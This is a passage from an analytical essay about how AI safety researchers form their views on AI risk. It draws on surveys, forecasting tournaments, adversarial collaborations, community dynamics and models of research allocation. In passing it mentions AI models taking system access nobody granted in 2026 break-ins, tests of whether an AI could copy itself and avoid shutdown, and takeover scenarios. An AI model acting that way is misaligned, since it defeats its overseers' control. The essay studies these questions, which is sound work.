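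He suggested that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. His most quoted figure overstates that unfamiliarity. He wrote that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing its name. The term roughly means that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 51% agreed with that.

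The correlation has at least three possible explanations. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. Having friends or colleagues in the field could lead people both to learn the arguments and to worry.

Field's sample makes the third explanation hard to dismiss. About 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. (The average scores he gives for this group are consistent with only seven people answering those questions.) Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and they scored 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement that risks are overstated. Suppose they also rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, and that it was unrelated to worry among the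 other 91% of respondents. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.18, so these few researchers could account for most of the −0.23.

In the best test of whether reading causes worry, Field randomly assigned survey respondents a short text. Some read an explanation of why alignment is a problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Others read Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies or Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and a comparison group read a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's text best. One objected that extrapolating trends as Aschenbrenner did would eventually lead to impossibly small transistors. After reading, people were slightly more worried on average, but Field found no clear effect of any text.

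He took this as a sign that the two worldviews resist change, but it is at most a weak one. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect. Reading a five-minute excerpt is also very different from the months of reading that usually come before a career change. His survey doesn't show whether familiarity causes concern, and it included so few safety researchers that it shows even less about why they became concerned.

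### Months of argument

A long debate should be a stronger test than a short reading. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war or another threat, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events up to two years ahead. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

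Critics blamed the format because AI was one topic among many, discussion tailed off, and some participants had apparently never met the arguments before. So the institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work by 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each participant met members of the other side on video calls and had to summarise their views.

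| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the debate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason.

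Each side could state the other's case, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith used the first form of the argument and *AI Survival Stories* used the second, and their estimates also differed widely. The sceptics also doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

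The choice of participants made agreement less likely. The institute picked sceptics who had ended the earlier tournament with estimates below 1%, which excluded anyone those four months had persuaded. It recruited the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. People selected for disagreeing strongly, some of them after hearing the other side at length, are probably harder to persuade than a typical newcomer. Changing sides is uncommon in other adversarial collaborations too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of academics about their experience, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% found the question too complicated for a simple answer.

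The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years, so a prosperous world under permanent AI control would not have counted. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the team's summary of the project, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

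When the team asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed widely about what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

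### What a crux is worth

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the team came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made forecasts on the best 33.

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. The discovery of a secret robot army would change everyone's mind, but hardly anyone expects it, so waiting to find out is worth very little. The team therefore measured a question's value of information, meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. It gave two examples of questions with a fairly high value:

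| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

A yes is good news for the concerned participant, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, and bad news for the sceptic. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because anyone who expects to be less worried next year should already be less worried now.

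Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, can put a number on what the answer is worth. For a probability p it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 25%, the concerned participant's uncertainty is 0.811 bits of entropy. The answer to the question will lower it to an average of 0.769 bits, a reduction of about 5%. The sceptic's question removes about 9%. Knowing whether AI would cause the catastrophe would remove all the uncertainty. For at least half the people in each group, the team found a question at least 5–10% as informative as knowing the outcome.

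A question can be informative to two people without bringing their estimates closer together, so the team also measured the value of discrimination, which is the expected change in the gap between two people's estimates once they learn the answer. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

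Large numbers were never possible on the sceptics' side. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already amounts to 0.1%. If one question could have settled most of the dispute, the two groups would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

The content of the cruxes is more useful than the scores. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. More theory was therefore unlikely to change the sceptics' minds, but an incident might. In the break-ins of 2026, models took access that nobody had given them, which is at least part of what the sceptics had asked to see, but no model showed that it could copy itself and escape shutdown. Asking the same 22 people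 whether they have now changed their estimates would test the cruxes better than their predictions of how they would change them.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was mainly because if people they trusted changed their minds, that would suggest there was surprising new evidence, though social pressure could also explain the result.

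The sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. On that view, eight weeks of argument over the probability had little bearing on what anyone should do.

### Who has forecast better so far

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 2022 forecasts against outcomes for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average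 probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

An earlier experiment by Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers had learned from their mistakes by the experiment's second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating AI systems' test scores.

This counts against the sceptics' conclusion less than it counts against one of their reasons for it, the assumption that change is usually slow. The specialists were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, by more than the superforecasters were, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

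Many of the remaining questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

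## How researchers become convinced: interviews, careers and communities

Clarke came to think that interviews would reveal safety researchers' motives better than a survey could. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, but McLean wanted their opinions on strategy. The standard questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how people might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made, but not why the experts had taken up the work.

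The answers do show how varied the experts' present reasons could be. At least seven accepted some version of the scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, had helped prove the best-known theorems about power-seeking. He said that language models usually do what the user had in mind, which is also why Mara doubted the classic argument. He thought an AI would take over only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of AI takeover at about 1%, and the chance of AI making extreme inequality permanent at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

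Four of the experts doubted that any simple story would capture what happens, and McLean often had to press people for even one plausible scenario. Holly Elmore cared less about which scenario was most likely than about the lack of reassuring ones. Unless she could see why AI couldn't cause a disaster, she would assume that it could, and she found that risk unacceptable. A survey question about which threat model motivates her would probably miss her reason.

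McLean asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This is a sensible way to collect opinions, but it hides how much they normally defer. Everyone interviewed already took AI seriously as an existential risk. Several of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. One reader also thought the sample leaned towards people at AI companies and people close to Open Philanthropy.

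### Why people take the job

The direct evidence on why people joined the field consists mostly of personal accounts, and of surveys that asked about something slightly different.

Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, describes two years of getting into the field. People told him to form his own view instead of working on something because cleverer people cared about it, and he found this so stressful that he almost gave up. He was already trying to enter the field, so he took his first steps towards the career before he had a view he was comfortable calling his own. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* tells a similar story with a less happy result. It opens at a role-playing convention in 2016, where the writer plays a terminally ill hacker who asks a superintelligent AI whether it can cure her.

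Someone who works at 80,000 Hours has described "deferring at a discount". They find the arguments of well-informed, very worried people persuasive, then lower the resulting risk estimate to allow for social pressure and similar problems, and end up near 5%. This is a reasonable way to use other people's judgment, but treating the 5% as a separate opinion partly counts the worried people's views twice.

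Personal accounts have a selection effect, because few people write them and those who do tend to be unusually reflective. Surveys reach more people. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, what had helped to get them involved. The survey was by invitation only and was meant to help the funder decide which community-building projects to support. A respondent could truthfully credit a student group or a website without saying which argument they encountered there, or whether an argument had mattered.

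Friends seem to matter a good deal. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 52% of women and 43% of men said personal contacts had been important in getting them involved. Those figures cover the whole movement, including many people who don't work on AI. A friend can influence someone in two very different ways, by bringing an argument to their attention or by making it awkward to reject.

MATS, a fellowship that places people with AI safety mentors for a few months, surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and received 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills were the most common answer in its table. These are benefits that people noticed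 afterwards, and may not be why they applied. An earlier MATS survey of 72 former fellows found 78% doing alignment work and one person working on AI capabilities, but these figures don't show why they chose that work.

In the winter of 2023–24, the programme's mentors rated how much a wish to reduce AI risk motivated each fellow. A score of 5 out of 10 meant the fellow cared somewhat but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. The median score was 8, and 85% of fellows scored 6 or more. A critic replied that many of the mentors worked at leading AI companies, so they were poor judges of whether prestige was drawing fellows to those companies. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at such a company, compared with 27% of the others. Those mentors may have been stricter, or their fellows may have cared less about the risk.

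Some researchers are also motivated by interest in the problem itself, and some people in the field prefer this motive. One mentor at a fellowship programme preferred fellows who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works to those who cared about existential risk. A critic claimed that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. One of the programme's leaders thought this was wrong, but said that its workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy had generally attracted little interest. If many fellows have never examined the arguments closely, they will mostly make up an answer on the spot when asked which argument convinced them.

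Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on the personality and values of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom had seen a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. The respondents placed a high value on compassion and scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly. Berg and his co-authors suggest that this sensitivity may help draw people to AI safety. But spending their days thinking about human extinction could also make people more anxious. The survey measured respondents at only one point in time, so its results fit either explanation.

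Even perfect evidence wouldn't show that Mara's career was, for example, 60% due to the argument and 40% due to her friends. She changed careers because she believed the argument, cared about strangers, liked the technical problems, knew people in the field and received a job offer. If she would have stayed in physics had any one of these been missing, each of them was necessary. Asking what she would do if one disappeared is more useful. She needs the money if she would leave after a 30% pay cut, and her work depends on the argument if she would leave after finding that takeover was impossible, though both could easily be true.

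The best available record of newcomers' motivations may be the applications to the summer 2026 MATS programme, though they were not collected for research. About 2,200 people applied, and the first stage included a question about their motivation. They answered before the fellowship could change their views. Applicants presumably wrote what they thought would get them in, but their answers would still show which reasons newcomers believe the field respects.

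### The field as a community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the field develops and spreads its beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, it formed when several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged.

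One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research that other community members have posted. No one needs to lie to the student or pressure them. But every source they consult belongs to the same community, so they are unlikely to hear about it if the community has made a mistake.

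Each part of this path could spread a belief in its own way. Forum readers vote for posts, and newcomers see the popular ones first. Forecasts spread without their reasons, because Carlsmith's 5% is much easier to repeat than his six premises. Fellowships let established researchers choose who comes next, and they may well choose people who agree with them. Student groups bring in people who haven't yet formed an opinion. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their career plans.

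People in the field also have an incentive to recruit. *Now what?*, written by one of them, describes the reasoning that someone who brings in two others like themselves has doubled their impact. The writer jokingly calls this a pyramid scheme and points out that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do any research.

Prizes can reward agreement even when the organisers want disagreement. Jason Schukraft worked on an essay contest that Open Philanthropy hoped would change its own thinking about AI. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and acknowledged that the judges might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone whose style and assumptions were unfamiliar. The staff considered using outside judges but decided against it, because outsiders would find it harder to know what would change the staff's minds. That reason is fair,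 but the decision meant that the staff judged criticisms of their own beliefs.

Funding links the interviews, careers advice and communities. When the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced an interview with Holden Karnofsky, then on leave from Open Philanthropy, it disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' biggest supporter and that Karnofsky's wife was the president of Anthropic. The podcast was right to disclose this, but a student who hears the same advice from a careers adviser, a funder and a company may still think that the three reached it separately.

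All of this would spread a true belief just as well as a false one. Physicists also have mentors, prizes, funders and a strong sense of which questions matter. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study doesn't show that safety researchers are more insular than, say, climate scientists or AI ethics researchers. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* goes further and describes a community sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps recreating. Showing this would require evidence that the urgency persists when the reasons for it weaken. The way the stated case changed after 2014 is some evidence of this, but Garfinkel, for one, did lower his estimate.

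Berg and colleagues asked researchers for their own views and for their guesses about what the community believed. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety work and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not. A newcomer who defers to what the community seems to believe could therefore adopt a belief that few people hold. The finding is tentative because the guesses were about the whole community, while Berg and colleagues checked them against the views of 125 people who chose to respond. Some of the guesses may have been right about the people who did not respond.

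People in the field have said little about Ahmed's study itself, and the few comments on a LessWrong post about it were on how hard the abstract was to read. But many accept the general worry it raises. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks by building their own institutions outside universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a response to the reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Researchers would have to publish the materials behind their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their methods, so that people outside the community could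 check the claims.

### Are the arguments for high risk just easier to find?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has argued that the community's arguments look better than they are because of how people find and share them. A small group of intelligent people has spent years producing arguments that AI is extremely dangerous, and no group has spent as long producing counterarguments. Someone who hears the case and thinks the risk is one in a million usually moves on to something else rather than spending ten years refining their objections.

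One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to religious apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it, so a believer can find a prepared answer to nearly every common objection, while few critics have prepared replies to those answers. The believer may sincerely feel that they win every debate, but winning is weak evidence when one side has done most of the preparation. This doesn't mean Christianity is false, and the forecaster noted that defenders of evolution also have lists of prepared answers.

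Sempere noticed the same pattern in how people win over newcomers. Some of the most worried people say that each newcomer doubts the argument for their own peculiar reason and has to be persuaded individually. Suppose 20 newcomers each bring a different objection, and an experienced advocate leaves each of them 80% sure that their own objection fails, which may be enough to convince them. If the objections are independent and any one of them would defeat the argument, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The newcomers don't see this because each hears only their own objection. Real objections overlap and most would only weaken the argument, so the true figure would be much higher than 1%, but anyone who has only heard objections one at a time should be less confident.

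He also distrusted some of the settings where people became convinced. He had been involved with a rationality camp for young people, and thought separating people from their normal lives made them much more receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. He found it suspicious that people so often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based.

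Sempere thought AI risk was important and put the chance of doom at around 10%. He was arguing against people who put it at 70% or 80%.

Rob Bensinger, whose survey had found many safety researchers fairly pessimistic, gave two main replies. The first was that the search for arguments has diminishing returns. The debate is old, and people have worked hard on both sides. Putting ten times as much effort into one side matters a great deal when people are looking for the tenth argument, but very little when they are looking for the thousandth. Anyone can now read what both sides have found and judge for themselves.

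Whether Sempere's argument works depends on how much total effort sceptics have made. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments to find, and each year of one person's work has a 10% chance of finding each of them. If believers have put in 50 years and sceptics 5, believers will have found nearly all of theirs and sceptics only about 8. If believers have put in 500 years and sceptics 50, both sides will have found nearly everything. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, but Sempere's argument works only in the first. Bensinger himself thought the effort against AI risk had been shallower, more like preparing for an argument at the water cooler than full-time research, which suggests that the debate was then closer to the first case. Critics such as Grace and Thorstad have since done some of the missing work, and their best objections were about steps that supporters had left undefended, as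 we would expect if Sempere were right.

Bensinger's second reply was that the social pressure against taking AI risk seriously is stronger than the pressure in favour. Outside the community, the idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction, and people who take it seriously risk looking foolish. He said that having time and friends to discuss it with helped him weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them. He had also attended two workshops run by the group that had organised Sempere's camp until 2019, and found neither dishonest.

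He is probably right about the wider culture, especially before 2023. But the two pressures act on different people. Ridicule from outsiders keeps some people from ever considering AI risk, while approval from colleagues affects those who already work on it. A researcher who lives with three other safety researchers and works with thirty more doesn't get a balanced view just because outsiders would ridicule them.

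### Sceptics and company staff

Careers and friendships can influence sceptics of AI risk too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the stereotypes that AI ethics researchers and safety researchers have of each other. Ethics researchers accuse the safety side of drawing on a narrow group of wealthy, highly educated white men who worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. Safety researchers accuse the ethics side of dismissing catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments.

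The charge of narrowness has some basis. Most of the researchers who answered Berg's survey were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only four respondents called themselves conservative. A group like that could easily overlook something. But someone who has spent fifteen years studying biased software also has reasons to hope that bias remains the main problem, since a government that decides extinction is more urgent may move its money and attention elsewhere. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising their concerns, then saw the same companies adopt the language of safety. Their anger is understandable, but it could make it harder for them to accept a sound argument from the other side.

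The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research makes this worse. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats the two as research silos that share many terms but differ in motivation and scope. A sceptic who reads only ethics papers has the same problem as Ahmed's imaginary student.

People at AI companies have more money at stake than either group. After three researchers at an organisation that worked on forecasting and evaluating AI left for a new startup, a forum user called casebash argued that a large sum can stop someone from considering obvious alternatives, and that the person will then sincerely believe they decided for other reasons. Casebash didn't claim to know why the three had left. If the argument is right, asking company staff whether money affects their judgment won't reveal much.

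Researchers' jobs can bias their views of AI risk in more than one direction. An engineer who builds more powerful models has a financial reason to think they are safe. A safety researcher at the same company has reason to think the danger is serious, because otherwise the company wouldn't need them, and reason to think it is manageable, because otherwise they should probably resign. The most comfortable belief for this person is that AI is very dangerous but that their own employer can make it safe. Berg's respondents mostly rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI capabilities. They may be right, but this belief is convenient for anyone who does such research. But roughly two thirds of them seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, which would be inconvenient for those employed by the leading companies.

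Statements against someone's own interest deserve some extra weight. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government to help pace automated research, a policy that could cost them money. A sceptic with no stake in AI who concludes that the danger is real, or a safety researcher who concludes that it is small, provides similar evidence.

### How many opinions there really are

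If 50 safety researchers agree about something, their agreement is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose each of them estimates a quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

where n is the number of people. The average of m fully independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

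m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 ÷ 15.7, or about 3.

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Adding people barely helps once the group is fairly large. With a correlation of 0.3, even a million researchers would be equivalent to no more than 3.3 independent opinions. Adding two equally well-informed outsiders with independent errors to the original 50 researchers would raise the total from 3.2 to 5.2.

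Nobody has measured the correlation among safety researchers' views, and 0.3 is only an example. The correlation probably varies by question. Researchers disagree a great deal about which catastrophe is most likely, so they can't all be copying one source on that. They agree much more that AI risk is worth working on, but people who think otherwise rarely become safety researchers, so this agreement would be very weak evidence even if everyone had reached that view independently.

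Agreement within a group is misleading when its members share the same error, as when fifty researchers all rely on one mistaken forecast. Shared opinions alone are not a problem, because fifty doctors who have read the same sound trial will agree for a good reason. Sceptics can share errors too, as the superforecasters did when they underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

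Some critics reject the field's conclusions because of its history. *Whose Safety?* (2026) ties AI safety to eugenics, citing work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects prominent people and organisations in the field to overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers reply that this conflates quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

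Philosophers discuss this kind of argument as the problem of irrelevant influences. Most people's political and religious beliefs depend partly on where they grew up, which has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. Roger White has argued that learning about such an influence undermines a belief only when it provides further evidence of a mistake, for example by revealing that equally capable people with a different upbringing reached the opposite conclusion. Adam Elga has asked whether people should worry when they learn that they were lucky to become rational. Someone who had a good teacher by chance may still reason well. The problem is harder when the same influence shaped both a belief and the standards the person now uses to check it.

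Katia Vavova proposes that people should become less confident in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on their reasons for holding it. Without this requirement, a believer could dismiss any worry about what influenced them by saying that the influence had luckily led them to the truth. But people don't have to become less confident just because they lack independent proof that they are right, since hardly any belief would meet that standard.

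By this test, the charge about eugenics gives almost no reason to doubt that AI models broke into real companies' systems, since anyone can check that without sharing the field's values. It gives somewhat more reason to examine claims about which futures would waste humanity's potential, because the values of the people who framed that question could affect the answer.

The camp Sempere describes would be a stronger case for doubt, if his description is right. Suppose it would convince 60% of its participants that AI will probably kill everyone, whether or not that was true. A participant's conviction would then be no evidence for the claim, and a participant who learns this should return to their earlier view and look at the arguments again.

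In her talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace describes how she came to the field. On Grace's first day in America, in 2008, Anna Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after her for a couple of days, told her about AI risk and thought she should stop what she was doing and work on it. Grace wasn't convinced, but she said she would think about it. She gave the talk about her conclusions fifteen years later.

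Her career was partly a matter of luck, since she might never have worked on AI if a different stranger had looked after her. The meeting led her to consider the question, but it doesn't explain her answer. She was unconvinced when she first heard the argument, which suggests that Salamon's enthusiasm was not enough to persuade her. She later published some of the best objections to the standard case, though she still thought the risk was a reasonable concern.

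Some independent reasons for caution remain. Grace has spent many years among people who think AI risk is extremely important, and her organisation depends on funders who agree. Salamon may also have spoken to many other visitors who thought about it, decided it was nonsense and never gave a talk. Someone who knows only that Grace takes AI risk seriously should allow for all this. It matters much less for her specific arguments, such as the one about the chess player who has no reason to save for a better coach, because readers can assess those without trusting her.

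## Should researchers' motives set research priorities?

A researcher's motives are weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but they may be a good guide to what that researcher should work on. Funders have to decide how much weight to give those motives whenever an applicant wants to study one danger and the funder thinks another needs more people.

### What motives are good for

Motivated people persist, which can help a field even when the evidence seems to be against them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. Continents do move, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people like du Toit carried on,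 though he allows that du Toit may have been irrational.

People who stay with a problem also gain knowledge that nobody writes down. Someone who has spent six years training small models to deceive their testers can often tell a real result from a bug at a glance. If she switches to drafting treaties, she can't use most of that knowledge. Motives also tend to match skills, since people usually enjoy what they are good at.

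The least obvious advantage is that people with different motives spread out across different lines of research. Kitcher imagines that an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 shifted the evidence between two theories of chemistry from 51–49 to 49–51. If every chemist had followed the evidence exactly, they would all have worked on the old theory that morning and the new one that afternoon. Anyone directing the field would have wanted some chemists to switch more slowly, so that both theories had people working on them.

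### Where motives go wrong

Suppose a former colleague of Mara's joined the field in 2015 for the same reason she did, and has spent ten years trying to write down human values precisely enough for a machine. Like her, he no longer thinks that a badly specified goal is the main danger. He keeps working on the specification problem because he has two students, a half-written book and a grant devoted to it. He is as persistent as du Toit was, but unlike du Toit, who still believed in continental drift, he no longer believes in the reason he started.

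Nobody knows how common this is. The 2020 survey found that most safety researchers had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario, but it didn't cover whether they had changed projects. The colleague's work may also be useful against some other danger. He could find out by asking himself whether he would apply for the same grant today and how he would justify the work.

Motives also lead people to crowd onto famous scenarios. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expert Survey* that without better guidance, newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing ideas, and neglect less publicised work that would achieve more. If ten people joined the field because of the same book and each followed their motives, all ten would work on the same problem.

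### Ten researchers and two dangers

Kitcher worked out how much a research community can lose when everyone chooses the same method. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule, and they can either use X-ray images or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so each chemist sensibly uses them. But only model-building would have worked, so none of them finds the structure.

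His example is about two methods for solving one problem, but the same arithmetic can apply to two dangers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that catastrophe A is on its way, a 30% chance that B is, and a 20% chance that neither is. They never both happen. Ten researchers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a way to prevent the danger they work on. If n of them work on A, the chance that all n fail is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that a catastrophe is on its way and the group prevents it is

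0.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.27 |

The best split is six researchers on A and four on B, even though A is the more likely danger. A tenth researcher on A makes a difference only if A is coming, the other nine have failed and she succeeds, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 1.3%. If she is instead the first person to work on B, her probability of making a difference is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

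The best priorities also depend on the size of the field. If the researchers arrive one at a time, the first three should all work on A. The fourth would add 5.1 percentage points by working on A and 6 by working on B, so she should start on B. Concentrating on the danger researchers thought most likely made sense when hardly anyone worked on AI risk, but it is a much worse rule for a field with thousands of people.

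Spreading out helps only if researchers can make progress on the second danger, B. If each person on B had a 5% chance of success instead of 20%, the best split would be nine people on A and one on B, which would barely beat putting everyone on A. At 4%, all ten should work on A.

The same example can show how much is lost by ignoring motives. Suppose all ten researchers love A, and a funder moves four of them to B. If boredom halves their chance of success, the total is 0.47, which is still slightly better than leaving them on A. If boredom cuts their chance to a quarter, the total falls to 0.42, which is worse than leaving them on A. The funder would do better to hire four people who already care about B.

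### Credit, prizes and stubbornness

Kitcher thought that selfish scientists might divide themselves between problems better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever prevents the catastrophe wins a prize, and everyone working on the right danger has an equal chance of being that person. With all ten on A, each has a 4.5% chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so somebody moves. A second person also gains by moving. A third stays on A, where the chance is now 5.2%, because moving to B would lower it to 4.9%. The group settles with eight on A and two on B, for a total chance of 0.52. This unplanned split captures about three quarters of the possible gain.

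Scientists compete to make a discovery first, because the first person to make it gets the credit and the others get little or nothing, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains this custom as a way of distributing researchers among projects so that society benefits as much as possible.

The custom works only if people can tell who succeeded. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that studies of scientific practice cast doubt on them. Success is even harder to judge in AI safety. A method may stop a small model from deceiving people but fail years later on a much more capable one, long after its inventor has been rewarded with citations and a better job. People may also never notice that a method prevented a catastrophe.

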